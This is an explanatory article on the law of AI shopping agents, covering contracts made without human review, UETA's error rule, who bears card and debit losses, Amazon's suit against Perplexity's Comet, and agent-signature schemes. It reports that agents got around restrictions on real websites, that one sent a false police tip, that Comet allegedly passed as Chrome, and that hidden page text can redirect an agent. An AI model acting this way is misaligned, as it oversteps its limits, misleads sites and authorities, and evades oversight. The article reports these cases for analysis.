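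| Search | The agent compares offers and picks the subscription | No, unless it shows the customer its choice |
| Agreement to terms | The agent clicks "Subscribe", and the shop's software accepts the order | No, on either side |
| Payment | The shop charges the card saved in the customer's account | Only earlier, when the customer saved the card and let the agent use the account |
| Dispute | The customer sees a second charge and complains | The customer now objects |

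The agent can ask the customer for approval before paying. But a summary such as "Two bags, $52" would leave out the renewal, and a customer who had to check every term would save little time by using an agent.

According to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, consumer protection rules generally require customers to understand key terms such as cancellation rights. The shop displayed those terms, but only the agent was there to read them, and it is unclear whether that is enough. The agent may have understood the renewal and judged that the lower first price mattered more.

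### Contracts that no human has read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) of 1999 is a model law that states can adopt. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. New York has its own law. A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person they bind.

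UETA's definition of an electronic agent covers any program that a person uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* allows two such agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The dog food subscription can therefore be valid even though nobody at the shop saw the order and the customer never saw the terms.

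Section 14 also covers a person who deals with an electronic agent. It gives the example of someone who has reason to know that their actions will cause the agent to complete a deal. Since this is only an example, a receptionist who accepts a booking from a voice agent she mistakes for a human probably still makes a valid agreement.

The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) describe an electronic agent as a tool, rather than a human representative with a will of its own, and make whoever uses it generally responsible for the result. Similar reasoning makes a company responsible for its own agent, as in the Air Canada case. The comments also anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts room to adapt.

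#### The provision for errors

UETA lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake they made in an automated transaction with another person's electronic agent, but only if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it (West Virginia Legislature, *Effect of change or error*). The individual must also notify the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it.

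This rule fits a customer who types "22" instead of "2" on a website with no confirmation page. It fits the dog food order much less well, because the customer's agent, not the customer, made the error and dealt with the shop's software. If the checkout displayed the order before accepting it, the agent also had a chance to correct the error.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads the rule more generously, as letting customers reverse a transaction if their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. It therefore advises developers to let customers review orders first. That is sensible advice, but it is harder to see why a shop should lose its contract because a different company's agent lacked a review screen, and the wording about "another person" seems to refer to the shop's system.

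Ordinary contract law may still help if the shop should have noticed the mistake, though the dog food order would not have looked odd to anyone. Stanford Law School gives the example of an agent that books a hotel in France and leaves a note saying the guest is attending a conference in Paris, Texas. A human clerk would probably spot the mistake, but booking software might not. Courts would have to decide how much a company should notice when no employee reads its orders.

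### Who pays for the agent's mistake

A valid contract doesn't settle who ultimately bears the loss, because payment rules also apply. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that US credit card law treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the customer allowed, while apparent authority covers what the customer's conduct would reasonably lead someone else to believe they had allowed. The customer never allowed a subscription, but the shop saw an order from the right account with the right card, so the agent arguably had apparent authority.

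Customers can also dispute a credit card purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. Goodwin expects that in practice the merchant, not the bank, will bear the loss. The merchant could therefore lose the money even though it delivered what the order specified, while the developer whose agent chose the subscription might pay nothing.

Debit cards and bank transfers may leave the customer worse off. According to Total Retail, the federal rules, Regulation E, don't clearly address an agent that misinterprets its instructions. The rules generally don't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and hadn't yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. How this applies to software is unclear, but a bank could argue that a customer who handed over a login accepted the risk. Card networks voluntarily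 promise to refund unauthorised payments, but this would help only if the agent's payment counted as unauthorised.

Evidence will often decide these disputes. FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* points out that people usually fight over the loss because nobody can establish who acted, what the agent was allowed to do, or whether anyone agreed to the terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says that developers keep logs of what their agents do, and also rely on contract terms and features that prevent errors. A log could show that the customer asked for two bags and no subscription, but the shop would need access to it.

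Detection affects the legal result here. A shop that can't tell the agent from its owner has good reason to think the owner chose the subscription. If the agent had identified itself and passed on its instructions, the shop could have seen that they didn't include a subscription, and its claim to have relied on apparent authority would be much weaker.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, the text that tells a website which browser is being used. The terms also bar agents from the parts of the site that require a login. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's Comet shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon couldn't distinguish its activity from a human's. Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet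 as a Google Chrome browser" in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025).

Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop people from using their own assistants. It also said, in the statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that customers' Amazon logins stayed on their own devices. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet off Amazon, but an appeals court suspended the order in March 2026 before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

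The appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out its reasoning, which depends on how Comet works:

1. The browser on the customer's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions about what to do on the page.
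4. The assistant carries them out in the customer's browser.

By this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon. The assistant couldn't be the one gaining access either, because the law concerns access by a person. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider.

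The ruling decides only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws. It doesn't give agents a right to pass as human shoppers, and Wilson Sonsini stresses that claims under contract and other laws remain possible. The result might also differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon directly.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The case was still open then. The August ruling rests on a particular description of how Comet works, so new evidence against that description could matter a great deal.

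Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon told Muse's users in a popup that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had accepted. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon couldn't use robots.txt, the file where websites name the automated visitors they want to stay away, because Muse didn't identify itself by name. The popup suggests that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits another way. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

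Amazon has reasonable grounds for wanting agents to identify themselves, such as protecting accounts, but it also earns money from advertisements that an agent can ignore. A developer whose agent will be blocked as soon as it identifies itself has a strong reason to keep it anonymous.

### Proving identity and authority

A user-agent string is weak proof because any program can send any name. Newer schemes use digital signatures, in which the signer uses a secret key to produce a code that nobody else can produce, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. Payment companies and AI developers announced several schemes in 2025 that partly compete and partly work together.

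| Scheme | How it works | What the merchant can check |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its requests to the shop's website | The visitor is an agent that Visa recognises, and has come to browse or to pay |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard issues a substitute card number that only one registered agent can use | The payment comes from that agent and falls within set limits |
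| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The customer signs a "mandate" for a finished basket, or for a type of purchase in advance | The customer's device approved that basket or those limits |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | The customer approves an order in a chat, and the shop receives a payment token for that shop and amount | The token is valid for this order |

If the dog food customer had signed a mandate for the finished basket that listed the subscription, the shop would have had good evidence of consent. A mandate signed in advance would show only that the customer wanted dog food for under $60, and the two sides could still disagree about whether that allowed a subscription.

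None of the schemes can identify a human, because a visitor without a signature may be a person or an agent that hasn't signed. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the right person was holding the customer's phone, or that the agent followed its instructions. For example, hidden text on a web page can trick an agent into buying something else, and the agent would still sign the order. These schemes don't help on the telephone, because a receptionist can't check a web signature during a call.

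An agent may also act without a customer's request. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). These incidents happened during tests and internal use, not while an agent was shopping for a customer. A digital signature could have identified the company whose model sent the tip, but it would not have shown the police that there was no witness behind it.
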